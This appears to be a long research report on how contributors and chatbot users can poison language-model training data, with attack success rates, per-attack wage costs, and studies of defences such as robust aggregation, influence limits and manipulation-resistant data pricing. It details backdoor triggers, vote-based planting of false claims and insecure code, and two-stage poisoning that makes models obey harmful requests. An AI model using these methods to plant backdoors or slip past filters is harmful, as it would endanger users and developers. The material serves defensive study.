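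*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a case where clean data helped an attack meant to make a model answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With no clean examples, one model never got above 4%, even after 100,000 poisoned ones. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour appeared with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400.

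### Changing a model with votes alone

In most of these experiments, the attacker writes the text that the model learns from. A chatbot's customers only vote on answers that the model writes, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that votes can be enough to poison a model. A user gets the model to give a false answer some of the time, and votes for that answer when it appears. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model may start giving the false answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

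Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and used them to train two open models with seven billion parameters each. They report results mainly for Zephyr, one of the two. They mostly trained with KTO, which needs only single votes. The first claim they planted was that an invented animal exists. In the table, "two choices" means the model had to pick between a true statement and a false one, or between safe code and unsafe code.

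| Planted behaviour | Poisoned items | Clean items | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 51% to 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | Two choices | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Open-ended | 60% |
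| False claims | 5,000 | 5,000 | Open-ended | 16% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 | 1,800 | Two choices | 11% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | 200 | 1,800 | Open-ended | 5% |

The 73% result for false news is the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, because only about one item in 100 was poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model the same way, while votes on unrelated subjects do little to cancel them.

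The results for the invented animal are weaker than they look. A model that picks the false statement 51% of the time is close to chance. It no longer favours the true statement, but it doesn't clearly favour the false one, and even 65% is only a modest preference. The rate for the false news was already 34% before poisoning, because small models tend to make things up about finance.

False claims mostly failed to appear in response to open-ended questions, which are the more realistic test. With datasets of up to 5,000 items, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. Getting false claims into 16% of answers took 5,000 poisoned votes, half of all the data. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, 200 items were enough to produce them 93% of the time. The attack is therefore hard because the user can only influence training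 indirectly, through votes. The model learns to give the false answer in the odd circumstances the user created, but only partly carries it over to ordinary questions.

Insecure code spread more easily. The model could already write the program both safely and unsafely, so the votes only had to change which version it was more likely to produce. This is probably the most worrying result in the study, because someone who asks for a program may not notice that it skips a security check. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of the main experiments, so such a test would not reveal the attack.

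The 11% under DPO is far below the 51% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. A developer's choice of training method may therefore matter a good deal. The researchers tested small open models and could not examine any safeguards that commercial chatbots may have.

### Poisoning two stages of training

Different contributors often supply the data for different stages of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned data in one stage can make poisoned data in the next more effective. They tried to make models obey harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase was present.

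The researchers first poisoned the written examples that teach a model to refuse such requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals (2%) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced its success rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

The poisoned refusals still had an effect, however, when combined with poisoned preference labels. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals and none of the preference labels gave an attack success rate of zero after DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference labels alone gave a rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 examples) together with 1% of the preference labels gave 100%. The percentages refer to two different datasets, so the last two attacks used different numbers of poisoned items even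 though both add up to 1.5%.

The combination made a bigger difference when Sanderson and colleagues used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Poisoning only the refusals, or only 5% of the reward model's labels, had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked in the larger models but not in the smallest one. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are dangerous in combination.

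This requires a single attacker or a group that has agreed on a trigger. When the researchers gave each stage a different trigger, as two uncoordinated attackers would, each trigger acted separately and the poison from the later stage dominated. A contractor who writes examples on one project and rates answers on another could use the same trigger in both.

Some reinforcement learning uses software to check the answers and needs no preference labels, so contributors have no labels to poison. But people who run untrusted machines that generate the answers can still insert bad ones.

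### What the poison would cost

The table below converts these counts into wages, assuming $30 an hour, three minutes for each rating or vote, and 20 minutes for each written example or document.

| Effect | Poisoned items | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve a reward model's overall signal with random errors | 26,000 to 52,000 labels | 1,300 to 2,600 | $39,000 to $78,000 |
| Cut a reward model's safety score by 8 or 9 points | 510 chosen labels | 26 | $765 |
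| Cut it by about 20 points | 5,100 chosen labels | 255 | $7,650 |
| Make a small model favour a false news story when given two choices | 100 votes | 5 | $150 |
| Get false claims into 16% of open-ended answers | 5,000 votes | 250 | $7,500 |
| Make a fine-tuned model switch to German after a trigger | 50 to 90 examples | 17 to 30 | $500 to $900 |
| Make a pretrained model produce gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 83 | $2,500 |
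| Make an agent run an attacker's command | 500,000 documents | 167,000 | $5 million |

The votes would take up to about twice as long, because Hillel and colleagues' two models gave the false answer in only 47% to 68% of attempts. The documents would cost much less, because a language model can write them. Apart from the agent, none of these attacks would be expensive for a company or a government, and one determined person could afford a few of them. A paid contributor would spend nothing, because the requester pays for the poisoned work.

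The harder part is getting the right items into the training data. Writing jobs carry more risk than rating jobs, because a contractor who writes both the question and the answer can choose the subject and insert a trigger, while one who rates pairs someone else prepared can do neither. Chatbot users can raise any subject as often as they like, but don't know which votes the developer will use. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents included than by the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could always make it longer.

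### What filtering and limited access change

If an attack depends on the number of poisoned items, a developer can weaken it by using less of the data from an open channel. Training on a random 1% of customers' votes, for example, cuts the number of poisoned votes by 99% without changing their share. An attacker who needs 100 votes in the training data must then cast about 10,000, which takes 500 hours instead of five. If the developer also accepts at most five votes from each account, the attacker needs at least 20 accounts, and in practice many more because most votes go unused. How well this limit works depends on the defences against Sybil identities.

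A developer could also ignore votes on answers that the user had largely dictated, and limit how many votes on one narrow subject enter the data. Both rules would catch the kind of repetition in *LLM Hypnosis*, though Hillel and colleagues tested no defences.

A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents to make a large difference. The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. A filter that removes 80% of poisoned documents would therefore defeat an attacker who plants 500, because only 100 would remain. But the attacker could get 250 through by planting 1,250. Having to produce five times as many documents matters to an attacker who writes them by hand, but hardly at all to one who can generate them with a program.

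Some poisoned data is also hard to recognise. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven ways of cleaning their data, including some that relied on full knowledge of the attack, and none reliably stopped the attack. Shi and colleagues had more success with ordinary errors. When they used their tool to remove the 4% of pairs that did least to teach safety, the smaller reward model's safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2. They didn't test whether this would also remove deliberately reversed labels.

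A developer can look for damage after training, but needs a clean version of the model for comparison. Wu could detect random errors in as few as 10% of labels by comparing several trained models with a clean one. Developers seldom have a version they know to be clean, and the comparison would miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include its trigger. Certified defences avoid this problem by guaranteeing in advance that a stated number of bad contributions cannot change a given result.

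None of these studies reports paid contributors poisoning a production model. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could become one of the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but they say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning public web pages.

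## How far does robust aggregation protect a model?

A requester that can't find every bad contribution can still limit how much the ones it misses change the model. Suppose ten participants in a training run each propose a change to the same parameter. Nine propose values close to 1, and one proposes −100. The average is about −9.1, so one participant has reversed the direction of the update. The median is still about 1. Robust aggregation means combining contributions with rules like the median, so that a limited number of bad ones can move the result only a limited distance.

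*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no weighted average of everyone's updates can withstand even one bad participant. Anyone who knows what the others sent can choose the result exactly. If nine participants each send 1, a tenth can make the average 5 by sending 41. Researchers call such a participant Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, whether through malice or a hardware fault.

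An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad contributions that can move the result by any amount. For the average, any share above zero is enough. For the median, the breakdown point is one half, and no rule that relies only on the contributions can do better, because a bad majority can look like the honest group. A high breakdown point doesn't make a rule useful. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a system that always outputs zero is immune to attack but learns nothing.

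### Four rules for combining updates

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the proposed values, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed, equal share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value from each end removes the −100 and one honest value. The requester has to trim at least the attackers' share from each end, so it has to guess that share in advance.

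Norm clipping limits each update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If an update is longer than a limit τ, the requester multiplies every number in it by τ divided by the length, which shortens the update to τ without changing its direction. With a limit of 2, the −100 becomes −2 and the average is 0.7. Attackers cannot push the average past the limit, but enough of them can cancel out the honest updates. If a third of participants send −2 while the rest send 1, the average is zero. Lidin and colleagues use a stricter version of this rule, rescaling every contribution to the same size.

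Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one participant's whole update. A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluders can defeat it. Suppose eight honest participants send 1, one attacker sends −100, and a second attacker sends −10.2, the average of all ten values. The second attacker's total is about 9,070, while each honest participant's is about 10,330, so the rule picks the second attacker's update. With n participants, of whom f may be bad, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to only its nearest n − f − 2 neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. Here it counts six neighbours, so each honest participant's total is 0 and the second attacker's is about 756.

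| Rule | Result for nine values of 1 and one of −100 | Bad participants tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −9.1 | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | Just under half |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | The share trimmed from each end |
| Norm clipping, with a limit of 2 | 0.7 | No fixed share, but more attackers do more damage |
| Krum | 1 | f, if 2f + 2 < n (three out of ten) |

The original proofs for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum assume that honest participants draw their data from the same source, so their updates differ only by chance. Krum's proof also requires this random variation to be small compared with the useful part of the update, which is harder to achieve in a model with more parameters. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean can also exceed that of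 the best possible rule by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, that square root is about 32,000. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that has much stronger guarantees and is fast enough for large networks. In its experiments, the rule stopped many known attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

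Recruiting more participants helps only up to a point. Yin and colleagues show that, for one standard class of problems, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

(α + 1/√m) / √n

where m is the number of participants, n is the number of examples each one holds, and α is the bad share. If 10% of participants are bad, the two terms in brackets are equal at 100 participants. Beyond that, extra participants reduce the smaller term and leave the attackers' contribution to the error unchanged.

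### Tests on language models

Most early experiments used small image classifiers. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested the older rules on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Ten simulated participants fine-tuned the model through federated learning, each keeping its data private and sending only updates. When all ten were honest, the model scored 90.8 on a test of how safely it handles harmful requests. When three of them trained on harmful answers instead, the score fell to 51.7 with plain averaging, 51.5 with the trimmed mean and 60.2 with Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. With a different set of honest conversations, both robust rules did slightly worse than averaging.

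The test's design partly explains these results. Only three of the ten participants, chosen at random, took part in each round. About 71% of rounds would include at least one attacker, which is enough to break Krum's condition in a group of three. About 18% would include two or more, and then even a median fails. A requester that uses small groups would face the same problem, but the test doesn't show how the rules perform in larger groups.

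Tao and colleagues' own defence uses a classifier trained beforehand on labelled examples of harmful and harmless updates. It kept the safety score between 84 and 92 in the first set-up, but the attackers didn't disguise their updates. The researchers warn that a classifier trained for one model may work poorly on another.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need labelled attacks. It compares each participant's changes to the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, with the median of everyone's most recent changes to those layers, and uses no other changes. If the participants fall into two groups, it keeps the group closer to the median. The researchers tested it by training three types of small language model from scratch with 200 participants, up to 40% of whom trained on wrong words. At 40%, the resulting models predicted text better than those trained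 with any of six other defences.

Li and colleagues excluded from their study attackers who imitate honest changes, participants who return under a new name, and Sybil identities. All three are likely in an open network that pays anonymous strangers.

### Attackers who stay within the honest spread

Robust rules work best against contributions that look extreme, so a careful attacker sends ordinary-looking ones. Suppose five of 25 participants are malicious. The honest values for one parameter average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 because each participant trained on a different random sample. All five attackers send −0.8. About one honest value in six is even lower, so the attackers' values don't look suspicious. But they pull the median down to about −0.1, and the model takes a small step in the wrong direction.

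If this continues for 100 rounds, the parameter moves by about −11.5 instead of +20. Random variation among the honest participants would typically account for only about 3 of that difference, because it mostly cancels out across rounds.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule that ignores past rounds is vulnerable to this. However long training continues, some error remains. Their remedy is for each participant to send a running average of its updates, known as momentum:

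new average = (1 − β) × latest update + β × previous average

With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the honest values falls from 1 to about 0.23. Averaging doesn't shrink the attackers' push, because it is the same every round, so −0.8 is now more than four standard deviations from the honest average. The attackers have to push much less hard to stay hidden.

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from a reference point, usually the previous round's result. They proved that centred clipping works with up to 10% bad participants. In tests on image classifiers, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule tested, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) showed how to redesign the attacks to get around centred clipping.

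Momentum also requires stable identities. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method can reliably reach the right answer if the bad participants can change from round to round. They suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification, which open networks choose not to do.

These rules also do not remove any contributors. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean may reduce the weight of a strange update but do not record who sent it. An attacker can therefore try again every round, and a requester that relied on the median alone would keep paying them.

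### Honest minorities who look like attackers

A bigger problem arises when honest contributors have different data. Suppose seven of ten participants train on English text and three on Welsh, and a certain parameter matters only for Welsh. The English participants each propose a change of 0 to that parameter, and the Welsh participants each propose 1. The average is 0.3, so the model gradually learns Welsh. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean if the requester trims three values from each end. Krum picks one of the English updates. Under any of these three rules, the model never learns Welsh.

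The requester can't fix this by studying the numbers more closely, because three saboteurs trying to plant an unwanted behaviour could send exactly the same values as the three Welsh speakers.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this effect on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others and no attackers. When every participant had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules reached about 98% or 99% accuracy. When the participants had different digits, averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. With those two rules, the models had learned only the two or three most common digits.

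An attacker can create the same imbalance by copying one honest participant's updates. When five of 25 participants did this and participants held different data, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, but was still 92.7% with plain averaging. No filter can catch these attackers by examining their updates, because the updates are genuine.

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the Welsh example, the requester might split the ten updates at random into five pairs. Two times out of three, the Welsh updates land in three different pairs, so three of the five averages are 0.5 and the median is 0.5. Otherwise the median is 0. Over many rounds, the median averages about 0.33, close to the true average of 0.3.

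Bucketing makes the median easier to attack, because one attacker can spoil a whole group. With pairs, the median tolerates just under a quarter of participants being bad instead of just under half. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that random grouping will sometimes fail to reduce the differences, and attackers can save their worst updates for those rounds. It proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead, which brought the result closer to the true average in tests. But if the requester in the Welsh example allows for three attackers, each English update is averaged with the six other English ones and the median is again 0, so protecting against any three participants still means losing what three honest ones with unusual data could teach the model.

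Similar losses can occur even when everyone draws from the same data. If most updates are small and a few important ones are large, the median underweights the large ones. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which the average is 1.5 and the median only 1.26, and they warn that language tasks often produce such data.

### Limits on false preference labels

A false preference label can at worst reverse one comparison, so the risk comes from many false labels or a few well-placed ones. Corruption-robust RLHF is designed to learn good behaviour even if someone has changed a limited number of labels.

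Suppose 620 of 1,000 labels favour answer A over answer B, and the requester knows that an attacker may have reversed up to 100. Between 520 and 720 of the original labels favoured A, so A is still the majority's choice. If the attacker could have reversed 150, the original number is between 470 and 770, and the requester can't be sure that the majority chose A. A cautious method then chooses the behaviour whose worst possible result is least bad.

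*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an attacker who sees each honest label before deciding whether to reverse it. The learning algorithm is given the maximum number of labels that could be reversed, but not which ones were. A real requester has to guess that maximum. The guarantee doesn't apply if the guess is too low, and a guess that is too high makes the requester treat good evidence as doubtful.

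*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) limits the corrupted share of the data instead. It notes that in related problems the best possible guarantee worsens in direct proportion to that share, so doubling the share doubles the possible loss. Collecting more labels doesn't help if the same share of the new ones is false.

The paper's first method also assumes that the data cover all the relevant behaviour evenly, but real labels rarely do. If only 1,500 of 100,000 labels concern doses of medicine, an attacker who can reverse 1,000 labels (1% of the total) can reverse two thirds of the labels on that subject.

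### What a few trusted ratings can do

A requester can sometimes cope with a dishonest majority of raters if it rates a few items itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a requester that wants to find the best items in a large set by having people rate their quality. Some raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

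Reliable raters broadly agree with one another, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If 30% of raters are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. Dishonest raters can form the other two, but the requester can identify the reliable group by rating some random items itself and checking which group agrees with it. Without those ratings, the requester cannot tell which group is reliable, because the dishonest raters could copy the honest pattern exactly and apply it to the wrong items.

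In practice, two raters seldom rate the same items, so the program can't compare them directly. It estimates a complete table of which items each rater would put at the top, and favours tables in which many rows are alike. It also limits how many items each rater can put at the top, because otherwise someone who gave half the items full marks would have more influence than an honest rater who approved of only a tenth.

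The number of ratings needed from each person doesn't grow with the number of raters, if the number of items grows no faster. Let α be the reliable share of raters, β the share of items the requester wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constant factors, the method needs

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings from each rater, and about log(1/(αβε)) / (β × ε²) from the requester. If half the raters are reliable, the requester wants the better half of the items, and a loss of 0.2 is acceptable, the formulas give 10,000 ratings per rater and 150 by the requester. If only a quarter of the raters are reliable, each must supply 80,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the requester's is close to the minimum. Their result shows that a dishonest majority need not be fatal, but the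 method as it stands would be expensive.

The theorem also assumes that reliable raters make independent mistakes and roughly share the requester's ranking, so for preference labels, "reliable" means "agrees with the requester". A large group of honest people with different tastes would look like one of the dishonest groups.

FLTrust, a method for model updates, uses trusted data in a similar way. The requester computes its own update from a small clean dataset, then gives more weight to participants whose updates resemble it.

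### Influence that contributors have to earn

A requester can let people earn influence gradually. In *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007), each new rater for a recommendation system starts with a very small reputation. The system predicts how much someone will like an item, and each rating can move that prediction only in proportion to the rater's reputation. Once the true answer is known, raters who improved the prediction gain reputation and those who worsened it lose reputation. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami compare this with prediction markets, which reward or punish traders for the changes they make to a shared forecast.

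Suppose the system gives an item a 50% chance of being good, and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 says it is certainly good. The prediction moves a tenth of the way, to 55%. The system then calculates how much the squared error would change if the rater's answer replaced the old prediction entirely, and multiplies that change by 0.1. If the item is good, the error would fall from 0.25 to 0, so the rater's reputation rises by 0.025. If it is bad, the error would rise from 0.25 to 1, so the reputation falls by 0.075.

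A rater who damages the predictions loses at least as much reputation as the damage they do, and reputation can't fall below zero. Their total damage therefore can't exceed their starting reputation plus what they have gained by being helpful. If new accounts start at 0.001, a person with 100 of them can do at most 0.1 units of net damage, which makes Sybil identities much less useful.

This protection also leaves honest newcomers with little influence. According to IGERT, an American research training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that losing some information from genuine raters is unavoidable. In the worst case, any recommendation method that can withstand n fake raters must discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater. Withstanding a million fakes therefore means discarding about twice as much information as withstanding a thousand.

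An account can also behave well for a long time and then use the reputation it has earned to do harm. A rater might judge 1,000 cooking answers accurately, build up a reputation of 1, and then have full control over one prediction about medicine. The system measures both the earlier help and the later harm as prediction error, so the help offsets the harm, even though the requester may care far more about the medical answer. Separate reputations for each subject would help, but every honest expert would then have to build a new reputation in each one.

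Like Hao and Duan's method, the influence limiter works only if the true answer eventually becomes known. In a recommendation system, that happens when the person receiving the advice rates the item, but in RLHF the true answer often stays unknown.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that protects several groups of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. Its users decide separately whom to deal with, so each group can ignore the others. People who train one shared model can't make these decisions separately.

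### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

Most certified defences, which guarantee a limit on the damage in advance, assume that the attacker corrupts the dataset once, before training. A chatbot company that keeps collecting feedback faces attackers who can watch how the model changes and adjust their attacks. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate guarantees against such attackers.

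One analysis assumes that each new item is poisoned with a fixed probability, and that the attacker chooses the poisoned items knowing the current model exactly. Suppose a program keeps a running estimate of an average that is really 0. If 5% of the values come from an attacker and all values must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker can shift the expected long-run estimate by at most 0.05, however they time their moves.

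Most learning methods are too complicated for such a simple calculation. Write θ for the model's current parameters, θ′ for its parameters after the next item, and z for the item the attacker chooses. Bose and colleagues prove that the attacker's average long-run damage can't exceed the largest possible value, over all θ and z, of

damage(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ)

E means the expected value, and V can be any function of the parameters. Suppose the expression never exceeds 0.3. When we add it up over thousands of steps, all the V terms cancel except the first and last, so the average damage is at most about 0.3. A well-chosen V gives a lower limit, and Bose and colleagues search for such a V among simple quadratic functions.

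The requester can use the limit to choose training settings, such as the step size and the penalty on large parameters. Smaller steps and larger penalties can make the model harder to manipulate, but can also make it learn less. Bose and colleagues choose settings that give a low sum of the ordinary error and the weighted worst-case damage.

In tests on images with between 1% and 5% of the data poisoned, every attack tried did less damage than the method's calculated limit. The researchers then trained reward models on HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. An existing language model, BERT, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both the calculated limits and the simulated attacks showed that poor training settings left the reward model vulnerable. The settings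 selected by the method had lower limits on the possible damage.

Training a modern reward model adjusts all the layers of a large network, not just one set of weights on fixed features. Bose and colleagues leave such models to future work, so their method cannot yet certify the reward model behind a commercial chatbot.

### Small attacks with a consistent aim

A limit on average damage does little to prevent an attack on a narrow subject. If one question in 10,000 concerns that subject and the model gets every such question wrong, its overall accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase may not affect the average at all. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models were a negligible share compared with the 1% corruption that a defence might be designed to handle.

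Poisoned updates can also resemble honest ones. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants trained on 500 examples that included refusals to discuss a chosen subject, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party, and the shared model learned to refuse too. Honest participants' data also contained some safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so an update that encourages refusals is not suspicious in itself. General helpfulness and safety began to decline when a fifth of the participants were malicious, but a smaller group would cause less decline for the requester to notice.

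In runs like Covenant-72B, where the requester assigns the text, comparing participants' updates doesn't help if the text is poisoned. An honest participant who receives a poisoned document computes the correct update for it and so passes the poison on. A rule strict enough to discard that update as unusual might also discard an update computed from harmless text in a less common language, such as Welsh.

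## Can contributors raise their pay by splitting, copying or overstating their data?

Robust aggregation limits what a contributor can do to the model, but it doesn't measure what each contribution is worth. To estimate that, the requester can train the model with and without someone's data and pay for the difference in performance. That difference depends on the other training data, so contributors can change it by copying their data or spreading them over several accounts.

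### Three ways to price a contribution

Suppose Ana and two other people supply data, and the requester pays $100 for each percentage point of accuracy. Ana's data add 3 points if nobody else has contributed, 2 points if one of the others has, and 1 point if both have.

Under the leave-one-out method, the requester removes Ana's data from the full set and pays her for the resulting drop, which is 1 point, or $100. The method needs little calculation but can badly underpay or overpay contributors. If two people hold identical data, removing either copy changes nothing, so neither earns anything. If two people's data are useful only together, removing either person's data eliminates all the value, so the requester has to pay each of them the model's full value.

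The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines the contributors joining one at a time in random order. It pays each of them the average amount their data add on arrival. Ana is equally likely to come first, second or third, so she earns (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2 points, or $200. For n contributors the formula is

pay = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S plus the contributor) − v(S)]

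where the sum runs over every group S of the other contributors, |S| is the number of people in the group, and v is the value of a model trained on a group's data. The payments add up to the value of the full model, equal contributions earn equal pay, and useless data earn nothing. An exact calculation needs a separate model for every possible group. Twenty contributors form more than a million groups, so in practice requesters have to estimate the value from a sample.

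The Banzhaf value gives every group of the other contributors equal weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each person was in the group. Ana then has a 1/4 chance of adding 3 points, a 1/2 chance of adding 2 and a 1/4 chance of adding 1, so her average contribution is again worth $200. Banzhaf payments don't generally add up to the value of the model.

### Why splitting pays

A contributor paid by the Shapley value can sometimes earn more by splitting their data across accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows this with a case like the following. Ben has the English half of a translated book and Chloe has the French half. The halves are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each person gets 1/2. Ben then submits his half in two parts from two accounts, and the model needs all three parts. If the parts arrive in random order,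 each account adds the value only when its part comes last. This happens a third of the time, so each account earns 1/3 and Ben gets 2/3 in total for the same data.

If a model needs the data of n contributors and one of them splits into k accounts, that person's pay is multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1)

With ten contributors, someone who opens ten accounts raises their share from 10% to 53%.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every reported account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains from false names. Ben's case proves this, because an exact rule must pay him 1/2 when he uses one account and 1/3 per account, or 2/3 in total, when he uses two. The theorem doesn't rule out payments that are fair to people rather than accounts, but the requester then needs some evidence of which accounts belong to the same person.

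Under the raw Banzhaf value, by contrast, splitting never helps Ben in this example. An account adds value only when every other account is present, and the chance of that is 1 in 2^k when Ben has k accounts. He earns k/2^k in total, which is 1/2 with one or two accounts, 3/8 with three and 1/4 with four. But when he splits, the requester pays out less than the model is worth. With Ben on two accounts, each of the three accounts earns 1/4 and the requester keeps the remaining 1/4. If the requester scales up the payments to distribute the full value, each account gets 1/3 and Ben again earns 2/3 in total.

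### Copies

An exact copy adds nothing to a model that already has the original, but it can raise the contributor's pay. The table shows what Ana earns in total if she submits the same data from several accounts.

| Payment rule | One account | Two accounts | Three accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | $200 | $233 | $250 |
| Banzhaf | $200 | $200 | $150 |
| Leave-one-out | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Robust Shapley | $150 | $133 | $80 |

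Under the Shapley value, the first of Ana's accounts to arrive gets the credit for her data. The more accounts she has, the earlier the first one tends to arrive, and early data are worth more, so extra accounts raise her total pay. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, proved that this happens whenever extra data bring diminishing returns and copies add nothing. As Ana adds copies, her pay rises towards the $300 her data would earn if nobody else had contributed, with the largest increase coming from the first copy.

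Han and colleagues designed the Robust Shapley value to remove this incentive by giving less weight to small groups, where Ana's data add most. They tested the rules on two image datasets and one of forest records, with three to five honest contributors and one who made copies. The copier's share of the payments rose under the Shapley value and fell under the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values. Leave-one-out payments were unreliable because they depend on a single comparison, which varies by chance between training runs.

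These rules discourage people from copying their own data, but not from copying other people's. If a stranger copies Ana's data, each of them gets $100 under the Banzhaf value, so Ana loses half her pay to someone who contributed nothing. Under leave-one-out, neither earns anything, so a competitor could copy her data to wipe out her pay.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes an earlier solution for organisations, such as hospitals, that pool their records to get a better model. Each account has to submit its own task and pay for the improvement it receives on that task, which offsets what a copy can earn. This works only if the contributors want to buy the model, and most paid contributors don't.

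### Shell companies

Splitting can also raise a contributor's pay when data are interchangeable. Suppose the first batch of data is worth $48 to a requester, and the next three add $24, $12 and $6. If two companies supply two batches each, each company receives $45 under the Shapley value, which is the average of the $72 its batches add if it arrives first and the $18 they add if it arrives last.

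One company now registers its batches under two shell companies. The other company can then also arrive after one shell and before the other, and in that position its data are worth only $36. This lowers the other company's average to $42, and the two shells together earn $48.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proves that splitting raises pay on average whenever the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, as it does here. The paper's solution is to calculate the Shapley value of each data item and add up the values in each group. In the example, each batch is worth $22.50, so a company with two batches earns $45 however it registers them. The paper also proves that this is the only rule that both meets a set of fairness conditions like Shapley's and makes a group's pay independent of how everyone else's data are grouped.

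Lee and colleagues tested the rule on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they fine-tuned on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They divided the credit for newly generated logos among the brands, then split Google's and Sprite's images into two groups each. With ordinary group payments, Google and Sprite each received more credit than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The new rule gave every brand a stable share.

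When pay is the sum of the values of individual items, the number of accounts doesn't affect it, but contributors can still manipulate the items. If Ben's half of the book counts as one item, he can cut it in two and again earn 2/3, unless the requester fixes the size of an item. Contributors can also still copy data. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand, but describe a general defence against both copying and shell companies as an open problem.

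### When contributors keep their own data

In federated learning, the requester never sees the contributors' data, so it needs their help to measure what the data is worth. The requester asks them to retrain the model on various subsets and compares the results. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how contributors can cheat in these comparisons.

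Suppose a hospital has three blocks of records and the full model is 90% accurate. Without the first block, it would be 89% accurate, so that block is worth 1 point under leave-one-out. But when the requester runs the comparison without that block, the hospital secretly corrupts the other two, and accuracy falls to 70%. The first block now seems to be worth 20 points. The finished model is unharmed because the hospital used its real data to train it.

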